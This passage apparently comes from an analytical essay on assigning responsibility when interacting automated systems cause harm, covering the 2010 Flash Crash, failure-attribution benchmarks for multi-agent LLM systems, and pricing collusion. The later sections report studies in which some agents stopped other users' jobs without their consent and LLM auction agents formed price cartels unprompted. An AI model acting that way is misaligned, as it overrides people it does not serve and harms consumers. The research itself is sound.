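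CME Group faced the accusation that the trouble started in its futures market. In 2010 it replied that its safeguards had worked as designed and that the problem lay in the highly fragmented share markets. In CME Group (2015), it went further, stating that both the company and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. The regulators' staffs had found nearly the reverse. Berman explained that the shortage of buyers in shares followed the one in E-mini futures. CME Group also had an obvious interest in clearing its own market of blame.

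A more serious charge against the exchanges is that they did not interrupt the fall sooner. Stop Logic is designed to interrupt a chain of stop orders that would carry the E-mini more than six points (about half a per cent) from the last price in one run. It did not interrupt a fall of more than 5 per cent spread over four and a half minutes. If the exchange had paused trading at 2:42 p.m., the later crisis in shares might never have happened, so the omission arguably passes the but-for test. The fall was too small to activate the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all US share trading, and the exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in individual shares.

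The SEC and the CFTC shared in this omission, because they could have required common pauses. They had set up a joint advisory committee before the crash because they recognised that the futures and share markets were becoming harder to regulate separately. The regulators who investigated the crash were therefore among those who might have prevented it. This does not discredit their report, but it may help to explain why its lessons concern the market's rules more than the regulators' earlier neglect of them.

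The investigators thought the five-second pause had worked, so regulators and exchanges introduced more pauses. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500, which required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to about 1,000 companies and some funds. Within a few months it had paused trading in about a dozen shares. Such pauses give buyers time to return, but do not change how any program sells. The regulators also considered refusing trades outside a set price band while letting others continue. Berman favoured this because it would prevent absurd trades instead of cancelling them later, but he described it as treating a symptom.

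Until June 2010, no rule required exchanges to pause trading in a collapsing share. Under the new rules, an exchange that kept trading one could be blamed for neglecting an assigned duty.

### The data feeds

Aldrich and colleagues suggested late trade reports as another possible cause. US exchanges and dealers report their trades to a shared public record, and on 6 May some of the reports for SPY arrived increasingly late. A trader relying on the record would have seen old prices mixed with current ones. The delays began at almost the same time as the crash. When they reached 90 seconds, the rules required the trades to be marked as late, and the recovery began immediately after the labels appeared.

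Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, then come back once the labels had cleared up the confusion. Alternatively, heavy trading may have made some firms fall behind with their reports, so the delays were a symptom. Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary and did not choose between these explanations. They also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery, since the labels appeared shortly after the pause.

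Berman had already rejected the suggestion that delays were decisive. Some of the firms he interviewed had noticed delays, but most firms that supply buy and sell orders get prices directly from each exchange, not from the public record. The joint report did not treat delays as the main cause either. But the interviewees also said they had doubted their data, and a firm could doubt accurate data because the data differed from a late public record.

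Neither causal test gives an answer here, because both require knowing how traders used the late reports. If the late reports contributed to the crash, the people to question would be the dealers who filed them and whoever ran the reporting system. They could have foreseen delays on a busy day, since more trades mean more reports, but it is less likely that they could have foreseen the consequences.

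### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao with fraud and market manipulation, and the CFTC brought a civil case against him. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. His program placed large sell orders a little above the current price, where they were unlikely to trade, and he did not intend to complete them. Yadav (2016) reports in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that, according to the Department, these orders made up about 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market on 6 May. Prosecutors argued that this apparent glut of sellers had helped push the price down. Government experts supported them with an analysis of how such imbalances affect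 later prices.

Aldrich and colleagues concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not a but-for cause of the crash, because the market's condition and the fund's sale were enough to explain it. They examined every E-mini order in the data the exchange sells, which covers ten price levels on each side, at millisecond intervals. Sell orders well away from the current price had increased greatly in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if Sarao was spoofing. But on the sample days they studied, imbalances between distant buy and sell orders had little or no relationship to the price changes that followed, and any effects were tiny. They could not rule out that some trading programs watched distant orders and left the market because of them.

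They also argued that even if they were wrong, and the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Millions of actions in the market that day could have started the collapse, and nothing distinguished his from the others.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British prison. His plea does not settle the dispute about what caused the crash, because neither offence requires proof that he caused it.

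The but-for and NESS tests can give different answers in a case like Sarao's. Suppose a market collapses when selling pressure reaches 100 units. A fund supplies 55, fifty ordinary sellers supply 1 each, and a spoofer supplies 5, for a total of 110. Without the spoofer the total would be 105 and the market would still collapse, so he fails the but-for test. But the fund, forty of the ordinary sellers and the spoofer together supply exactly 100, and that group would fall short without him. He is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set and passes the NESS test, as does each of the fifty ordinary sellers by the same reasoning. If Aldrich and colleagues are right that distant orders hardly move prices, the spoofer's contribution is close to 0 instead of 5, and he may fail both tests.

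### Where the tests disagree

| Party | But-for test | NESS test | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund | Probably passes | Passes | Should have expected to push the E-mini down, but hardly to cause a crash in shares |
| Any one high-frequency trader | Probably fails | Passes if its resales added to the fall | Knew its own limits, but not the size of the fund's order |
| Exchanges and regulators | Arguably pass, for not pausing trading sooner | Pass on the same assumption | Knew that sudden falls were possible and that markets were linked |
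| Firms reporting late data | Unknown | Unknown | Could expect delays on a busy day, but hardly their consequences |
| Sarao | Probably fails | Passes if his orders had a real effect on the price | Knew he was misleading traders, but could not foresee the crash |

The NESS test is the better guide to who contributed, since it does not rule out a high-frequency trader just because other firms would have done the same. But it also includes investors who sold a few contracts that afternoon for ordinary reasons, so it cannot by itself identify who was to blame. The but-for test produces a shorter list, headed by the fund, though that list depends on guesses about what would have happened without the fund's order or with an earlier pause in trading.

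Hardly anyone could have foreseen the whole crash, but the fund could have foreseen a sharp drop in the E-mini, and Sarao could have foreseen that he would mislead other traders. The courts punished Sarao for the harm he intended, although he has one of the weakest causal links to the crash of all the accused. The fund probably has the strongest link, and it broke no rule that anyone has identified. Convicting the person with the worst intentions may therefore leave the main causes of a harm unaddressed.

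### Why liability rules fit such markets badly

Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that this mismatch is general. US securities law relies mostly on three standards: fraud and manipulation require proof of intent, other breaches require proof of negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), and some technical breaches involve strict liability. All three are meant to make traders weigh the punishment against the gain from misbehaving. In her view, automated trading undermines that calculation.

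Nobody can approve each trade when a program makes thousands of them a second. People have to write the instructions beforehand and guess what the market and other programs will do, so even careful firms will make some errors. A firm can keep its program simple and predictable, but such programs earn little. A sophisticated program can respond to more situations, but it can also respond to them wrongly. If a careful firm will sometimes do harm anyway, the threat of punishment gives it little guidance on what to change.

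The other reason is that errors spread. Prices on different exchanges now move together almost instantly, and many firms' programs respond alike to the same news. A small mistake can therefore cause losses unrelated to the size or carelessness of the firm that made it. Strict liability adds little deterrence in such a case. A firm with $10 million can lose no more than that, so it has no more reason to prevent losses of $20 billion than losses of $20 million.

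The argument explains the outcome of 6 May fairly well. Liability based on intent covered Sarao's orders but not the crash. Negligence would have required a court to decide what a reasonable high-frequency trader does when every other firm is selling too. Strict liability for the whole loss would have made Sarao, or even the fund, liable for a trillion dollars.

But the fund is a poor example of Yadav's first reason. Its program was very simple and became dangerous because its only rule took no account of price. A price limit would have been an easy precaution, and the fund's earlier sale shows that it knew how to take one. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to leave the limit out. Liability would still cover only the harm that the fund should have foreseen, but no court considered even that.

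Yadav looks instead to changes in market structure, including closer supervision, better arrangements for compensation and controls on how far an error can spread. Trading pauses, which are one such control, work before anyone knows whose program is at fault, but they do not compensate anyone who has already lost money. On 6 May the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor whose stop-loss order sold shares at half that price bore the loss, and to recover it would have had to persuade a court that one of some 250 firms had caused it.

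## Whether each contribution can be traced and measured

Judging people individually requires a record of what each person did and a way to tell which of those acts helped cause the harm. The rival views require less evidence. Floridi holds every contributor fully responsible by default, so an investigator only has to find out who took part. Under Thompson's design responsibility, the investigator needs to show that a named overseer neglected a task. The harder it is to trace causes through a group of AI systems, the stronger the case for one of these views.

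Even a full record may not show how much each participant contributed. Researchers had every E-mini transaction of 6 May 2010, with the account behind it, and people still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. The programs trading that day mostly followed rules that somebody had written, and the behavior of agents built on language models is harder to trace.

### Two layers of opacity

Contributions are hard to trace partly because each model is opaque. A language model computes its next word through a long series of calculations, using billions of numbers set by training rather than by an engineer. An investigator can therefore have a model's exact input and output without knowing why one led to the other.

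Asking a model which step caused a failure may not help, because its answers can leave out information that is present inside it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models transcripts of failed runs by AI agents and asked them to name that step. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the numbers a model computes as it reads. One model named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the shorter transcripts, however they asked, but a probe of the same model found it in 48 per cent. However, a probe can learn superficial cues. Xu and Gao (2026) ran a different test in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, and their probe located 78 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted but only 31 per cent of those that arose naturally.

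Contributions are also hard to trace between systems. Srinivasan points out that when one company's agent hands a task to another's, usually nobody logs what passed between them, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Tracing becomes harder still when agents learn from one another. Campedelli (2025) warns in *A Criminology of Machines* that such agents can fall into patterns that nobody programmed and that may be "difficult to detect, explain, or control".

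Opacity between systems makes the causal criterion hard to apply, because nobody can see who did what. Opacity inside a model affects the volitional criterion more, because a developer who cannot explain why a model acted as it did can more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the action.

### Finding the agent that failed

Researchers have mostly studied tracing where it should be easiest, in a team of agents with one owner and one log. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, and asked language models to name the agent at fault in each run and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The short runs average 9 steps and three or four agents. The long ones average 29 steps and nearly six agents, so a random guess on a long run would find the right agent about one time in six and the right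 step about one time in thirty.

On the long transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent in 60 per cent of cases but the right step in only 7 per cent, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Such findings would be a poor basis for a court's judgement and would not show the agent's developer what to repair.

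Newer models do better, and researchers now have more demanding tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs. Unlike Who&When, which records only what the agents wrote, its logs also include what each agent was told, which tools it called and how the team was set up. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs with known causes, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then planting an error. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small model specially for the task.

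| Test | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short transcripts | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, long transcripts | Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| TraceElephant | An agent that searches the log | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant | Su and colleagues' trained model | 71% | 29% |
| Who&When Pro | Su and colleagues' trained model | 69% | 57% |

The Claude figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who tested five leading models. None found the right step in more than 52 per cent of short transcripts or 39 per cent of long ones. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long transcripts, so each one moves a score by nearly 4 points. Chen and colleagues had told their searching agent the correct answer to the task the team had failed. Without that help, it found the right agent in 59 per cent of cases and the right step in 26 per cent. Even the method with the best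 score in the table, 82 per cent, blamed the wrong agent more than one time in six.

*AgentTrace* (2026) reports far better results. Its method ranked the root cause first in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the field. The language model it used for comparison made 173 mistakes, and in nearly half of them it picked the step where the error became visible instead of the step where it began. People make the same mistake when they blame the Therac-25 accidents on the operator, the last person to touch the machine.

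A judge can score highly without tracing the cause of a failure. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent writes out its reasoning at every step up to and including the planted error but at none after it, a side effect of how the researchers planted the error. Xu and Gao found that choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 99.7 per cent of that system's 311 runs. Small models trained on these runs also scored at least 99.7 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 59 per cent and lost only 4 points, so its lower score is the better guide to how well a judge would do on a real failure. AgentTrace's results need the same kind of check before anyone relies on them.

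Xu and Gao also examined a test called Aegis, in which the judge has to name every agent at fault and gets partial credit for a list that mixes guilty and innocent agents. Blaming every agent scored 49 per cent, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50 per cent. When only exactly correct lists counted, GPT-4.1 scored 21 per cent and blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent. Blaming everyone can therefore look as accurate as investigating who was at fault if nobody counts the innocent parties who are wrongly blamed.

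### Whether there is one culprit

Most of these tests assume that a single step caused each failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which lists 14 ways teams of agents go wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises their work as showing that poor coordination and faults in a team's design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If the design is at fault, blaming an agent distracts the investigator from the person who chose the design.

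Human experts often disagree about the cause as well. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three people with between 5 and more than 10 years' experience in AI to read 289 logs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Each of the longer logs took an expert about half an hour. All three agreed on only 16 per cent of the marked steps, and 56 per cent were marked by just one expert. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For instance, one may think the agents should have begun by searching the web, while another thinks it was reasonable to begin by writing code.

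Experts agree more when they choose one step under shared guidance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, asked three annotators for the earliest step worth correcting in 536 failed runs by teams of agents, and all three chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases. In *CUADebug* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, annotators agreed on the exact step 86 per cent of the time before discussing their answers. In tests without planted errors, a judge can be scored only against the annotators' agreed answer, so their disagreement also limits what the score can mean.

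The answer also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, misses the error. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the invention, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed. They judge by role, much as Thompson blames an overseer who neglects a task. A log can show that the checker missed the error, but people have to decide whether that makes it more responsible than the agent that invented the fact.

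### Running it again

An investigator who suspects a particular step can apply the but-for test by correcting that step and letting the team continue from there. In *TrajAudit* (2026), researchers did this with 30 failed runs by coding agents, and all 30 then succeeded. They noted that this does not prove the step was the only cause. Correcting a different step might have worked too.

Chance complicates the test because agents can behave differently each time they run. When Luan and colleagues reran failed teams without changing anything, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time, so a team that succeeds after a correction may just have been lucky. To reduce the role of chance, they built a system that feeds the team its own recorded messages up to the suspected step and lets it act freely only after that. Replaying a run this way without any correction reproduced the failure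 81 per cent of the time. Correcting the suspected step once rescued 20 per cent of the failed runs, while starting again from the beginning, with or without general advice, rescued at most 7 per cent in three attempts. The difference is good evidence that many of the suspected steps mattered, though most runs still failed after the correction.

The recording itself may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 points in a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each snapshot and let a fixed program continue. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers,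 and once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched. Comparing copies of the same snapshot would not have revealed the fault, because the copies had always agreed with one another. The experiment shows that two recordings can look identical and still omit something that affected events. It does not show that published findings about agents are wrong, because no language model took part and the final result never changed.

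These methods all require someone who can stop the whole system, change one thing and restart it. A company can do that with its own team of agents, but nobody can do it with four rival firms or a financial market.

### Measuring each share

Even an investigator who knew what would have happened under every combination of acts would still have to decide how much each party contributed. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure called the *degree of responsibility*. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before a party's own act becomes decisive.

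Suppose a committee of 11 people passes a motion by simple majority. If the vote is 6 to 5, each supporter is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote could change the result. Then *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

The measure works well for the four firms that overloaded the online service. Each firm's requests would be decisive only if one rival dropped out, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If only three firms had run their agents, each would have a degree of 1. When a fourth firm joins, this measure halves each firm's responsibility, while Hu and colleagues' formula reduces it to zero.

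The degree of responsibility doesn't account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern address this with a separate *degree of blame*, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The degree of responsibility also depends on how many other changes were needed, but not on how likely they were. A voter whose vote would have been decisive only if five colleagues had switched gets 1/6, whether those colleagues might easily have switched or would never have done so.

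The degrees do not have to add up to 1. The 11 voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the four firms' to 2. This does not matter for blame if blame is not a fixed sum, but it makes the measure unsuitable for dividing a bill. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a fixed total. To calculate it, we consider every order in which the parties could arrive one after another. Each party's share is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival tips the outcome. Each voter in the 11 to 0 vote gets 1/11, and each of the four firms gets 1/4.

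The two measures differ more when the parties contribute unequally. Suppose the service again fails above 1,000 requests a minute, and one firm sends 900 while two others send 200 each.

| Firm | Requests a minute | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Small | 200 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Small | 200 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1,300 | 2 | 1 |

The service would have held if the large firm had sent nothing, so that firm is already decisive. A small firm becomes decisive only if the other small firm drops out. The Shapley value is based on the six possible orders in which the firms could arrive. The large firm causes the failure in the four orders where it arrives second or third, and each small firm does so in the one order where it arrives second, after the large firm.

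Because Shapley values are shares of a fixed total, each extra AI system on the list lowers the people's shares, as in the case of the leaked manuscript. The degree of responsibility avoids this when every party's failure was necessary for the harm, because each party's degree then stays at 1 however many parties there are.

Both measures depend on knowing what would have happened if some parties had acted differently. The Shapley value requires this for every possible combination of parties, of which there are 1,024 for 10 parties and over a billion for 30. The arithmetic is easy for the online service because its limit is a single number, but for most groups of interacting agents, nobody knows the rule that links their actions to the outcome.

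### Records that cross companies

Better records would help most with the opacity between systems. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry each time one agent hands a task to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because a log is little use if nobody can connect an agent to the company behind it.

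Parts of this system already exist. The US standards agency, NIST, announced an initiative in February 2026 that made agent identity a research priority. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published a format for recording agents' decisions and tool calls. Srinivasan thinks the missing part is a law requiring companies to use such tools. Companies have some reason to resist such a law, since the logs might show that they were at fault.

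The experiments on teams of agents give an idea of how much such logs could achieve. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their logs and tested the searching agent again.

| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the team's setup | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent was told | 56% | 19% |
| Neither of these | 54% | 17% |

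Srinivasan's log would include the instructions that pass between companies, but companies are unlikely to share how they configured their agents. An investigator would therefore probably be in a situation like the one in the second row, or a worse one, because each company's agent may also have received instructions that never left the company.

A log of handoffs also covers only agents that deal with one another directly. Alice's and Bob's pricing programs never exchanged a message; each read the other's public price. The four firms' agents had no contact at all. In such cases, the marketplace or the operator of the service holds the useful records, which is another reason to require platforms to keep them.

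*Operational Agency* gives courts a method for using whatever records exist. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with links showing how each influenced the others, and trace the harm back through it. They would also treat how each AI system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it makes predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care that a reasonable person would take. They aim to find the human choices behind the system and do not propose treating it as a legal person.

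In the main example, a user lawfully asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for any copying, and nobody can sue the agents. An investigator using the graph would follow the links from the copying agents to the one that launched them, and from there to its developer, its deployer and the user. If the developer had set no limits on what the launched agents could collect, that would presumably count against the developer.

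The evidence about safeguards is the most promising part of the method. An investigator can often establish from design documents and tests which limits a developer set, even if nobody can explain why the model acted as it did in a particular case. The links are harder to establish because each one is a claim that one party's act influenced another's. Experts disagree about such claims even when they have the full log of a single team, and drawing the graph organises the evidence without adding to it.

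Mukherjee and Chang admit that even the graph may not lead back to anyone's choices when an agent picks up a harmful strategy on a site like Moltbook. An investigator could probably still find out who put the agent on the site and what limits they set, but not whose agent the strategy came from. Any judgement would then have to be based on what the agent's owner and the site's operator should have guarded against.

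## Whether anyone could have foreseen or stopped the harm

Even with a complete record of who helped to cause a harm, an investigator applying Thompson's volitional criterion must establish what each party could have foreseen and done. Interacting AI systems make both harder to judge, because they can act faster than anyone can follow and often deal with systems that their owners did not choose. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, notes that most ethical theories connect people to outcomes through intention, knowledge and control. She argues that in financial markets serious harm can build up without any of these, even when nobody misuses a program and no program malfunctions.

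### Too fast for anyone to intervene

When programs trade within fractions of a second, as in the Flash Crash, people make the main decisions beforehand, when they write the programs and let them run unattended. Someone who chooses a system that leaves no time to intervene cannot easily use lack of time as an excuse afterwards. They have a better excuse when the danger lies in how other people's systems will react, because testing their own program alone would not reveal it.

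Agents can also act too quickly to coordinate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 people whose AI agents arranged a shared food order or a trip. One person in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agents could message one another, but an agent could place the order before reading its messages.

In 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. In only 47 to 67 per cent did that agent have the request in front of it when it placed the order. When it did, the order respected the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it did not. The researchers then reran failed groups with an ordering system that stopped agents from checking out with unread messages. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 73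 per cent of the failed runs respected the request when rerun this way, against 46 per cent when rerun unchanged. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

The person who wanted the side dish had done everything that could be expected of them. Whoever runs the ordering system could have prevented many of the failures with one rule that no user could impose.

Being able to switch off one's own system gives less control than it seems to. Svetlova quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that users who stop understanding a market may all turn off their AI tools at once, much as many firms stopped buying shares on 6 May 2010. Each user might then wait for the others to turn their tools back on first.

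### Counterparts that nobody chose

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Four agents make 6 pairs and sixteen make 120. The 1.5 million agents on Moltbook made more than a trillion pairs, so no owner could have tested an agent against more than a tiny fraction of the others it might meet.

Paliskara and colleagues measured how much a group can lose when each person uses a separate agent. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. They chose requests that the models could easily handle one at a time, so that differences in the results would reflect coordination rather than skill.

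In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight AI computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but there wasn't time to check them all. In a third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, which could see them only by moving someone else's appointment.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent for each user |
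|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The budget and release scores are the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced got a new one. Teams sharing the computing budget scored far lower still when their agents could not communicate, getting 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

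Some of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group gained while somebody lost a job to an agent belonging to a stranger. (Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

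The losses were preventable. The clinic's Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent, when every agent was given three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the budget teams at every size. But the researchers could instruct every agent because they ran the whole experiment. They point out that nobody may be able to appoint a leader when systems belonging to different people meet. A patient could foresee the muddle at the clinic and still have no way to change the other patients' agents.

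Much of this research refers to *Multi-agent risks from advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Paliskara and colleagues cite its warning that miscoordination and conflict between agents carry some chance of catastrophe. The report also lists collusion, the subject of the work on pricing, as a risk.

### Copies of one model

When people decide separately, their choices often balance out. Some drivers who hear of a traffic jam will change route, and others will stay on theirs because they assume everyone else will change. But copies of one AI model may all reason the same way, and then their errors add up.

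Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The warning shifted two other families of models in the same direction, but they didn't get stuck on one road. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

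*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that the trouble comes from the agents' similarity. It compares groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, the agents saw no extra number in their instructions, in some they all saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
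|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The agents chose the most popular option about as often when they shared a number as when they had different numbers. For Sol, the counts were 160 and 158 out of 216. Different numbers helped because the agents choosing that option were spread more evenly across the groups. The method failed with a third model, Haiku, whose agents chose that option whatever number they saw.

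A driver who asks an AI agent for a route has no reason to know which model other drivers use, so they have a good excuse for the jam. The model's developer and the service that sends the warning have a weaker excuse, because either could test the message on 50 copies of the model beforehand. Svetlova notes that in finance a few suppliers may provide the same algorithms and data to many firms. In that case few companies would need to run such tests, though a supplier would have to test more than whether its product works well for each customer.

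### Prices that rise without an agreement

Programs that learn to set prices are harder to predict than Alice's and Bob's fixed rules, because nobody writes the rules these programs end up following. Pricing software was common before AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that by 2015 more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices.

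They tested programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of recent prices and its own next price. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from choosing that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

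α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much later profits count. If α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the profit is 8, and the old estimate and the best estimate for the new situation are both 100, then the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.3. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete in 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting they examined. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, they could not communicate, and they began with no knowledge of the market. They consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. Prices fell as the number of firms rose but were still substantially above the competitive level with three or four.

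Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn £10 a day at a high price. If Alice cuts her price, she earns £15 that day, but Bob cuts his in response and both earn £6 a day for three days before prices recover. She gains £5 and then loses £12, so she does better to keep her price high. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in their programs, where a price cut led to a limited period of low prices and then a gradual return to high ones.

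*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reproduces the pattern but disputes that it works as a punishment. The programs responded in the same way to any unexpected price, even an increase. When they faced an opponent that did punish undercutting, they undercut it anyway, despite the punishment. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied a more advanced learning method and found genuine deterrence in 36 per cent of simulations. In most of the others, a firm could have gained only hundredths of a per cent by undercutting.

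Customers overpay in either case. An owner would lose money by competing where punishment works, and would gain almost nothing where it does not. Both owners see good profits, so nothing in the accounts would prompt them to investigate the program.

### How soon, and in which markets

For some years firms had a reason not to worry about collusion, because pricing programs learned slowly. The programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize, although prices began to rise much earlier. Frick's could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, which take about five weeks if prices change every minute and 137 years if they change once a day.

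Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached high prices, and that the wording of their instructions mattered. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises their work, explains that older pricing programs needed long training and that competitors might exploit them, whereas language models may avoid both problems. Written instructions also show human choices more clearly than an older program's table of estimates. A firm can test several wordings and see what prices each produces, which makes it harder to claim that the outcome was beyond its control.

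The laboratory results may not carry over to every market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that earlier studies mostly tested identical or nearly identical agents against one another, while real firms differ in what they know and how patient they are. Most experiments also involve only two firms, and collusion is harder to sustain among many.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the best evidence from a real market, which comes from German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This closely resembles an emergent harm, since neither station's software was enough to produce it alone. The two stations also have different excuses, because the first to adopt the software could not be sure that its rival would follow, while the second, if it knew what its rival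 was using, was better placed to expect the rise in margins.

Either station could have lowered its prices by hand, which would have helped its own customers whatever its rival did. A patient at the clinic had no such power over the outcome. A station's strongest excuse is therefore ignorance. That excuse is limited because a station can see its own margin growing, but it may not know what the competitive price would have been, and it could reasonably think the software had found prices customers were willing to pay.

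The marketplace operator may have more control than the firms. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which agents that kept dealing with the same partner learned to charge higher prices. The operator decides whether agents stay with one partner or meet several, so it can affect prices without knowing how the agents work.

Competition law is a poor fit for pricing programs that collude without communicating because, as Calvano and colleagues note, it typically targets explicit agreements between rivals. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, by contrast, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels, without any instruction to collude. One proposed that all the sellers ask the same price in the next round. Messages like that are evidence of an agreement, which programs that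 only observe each other's prices don't leave.

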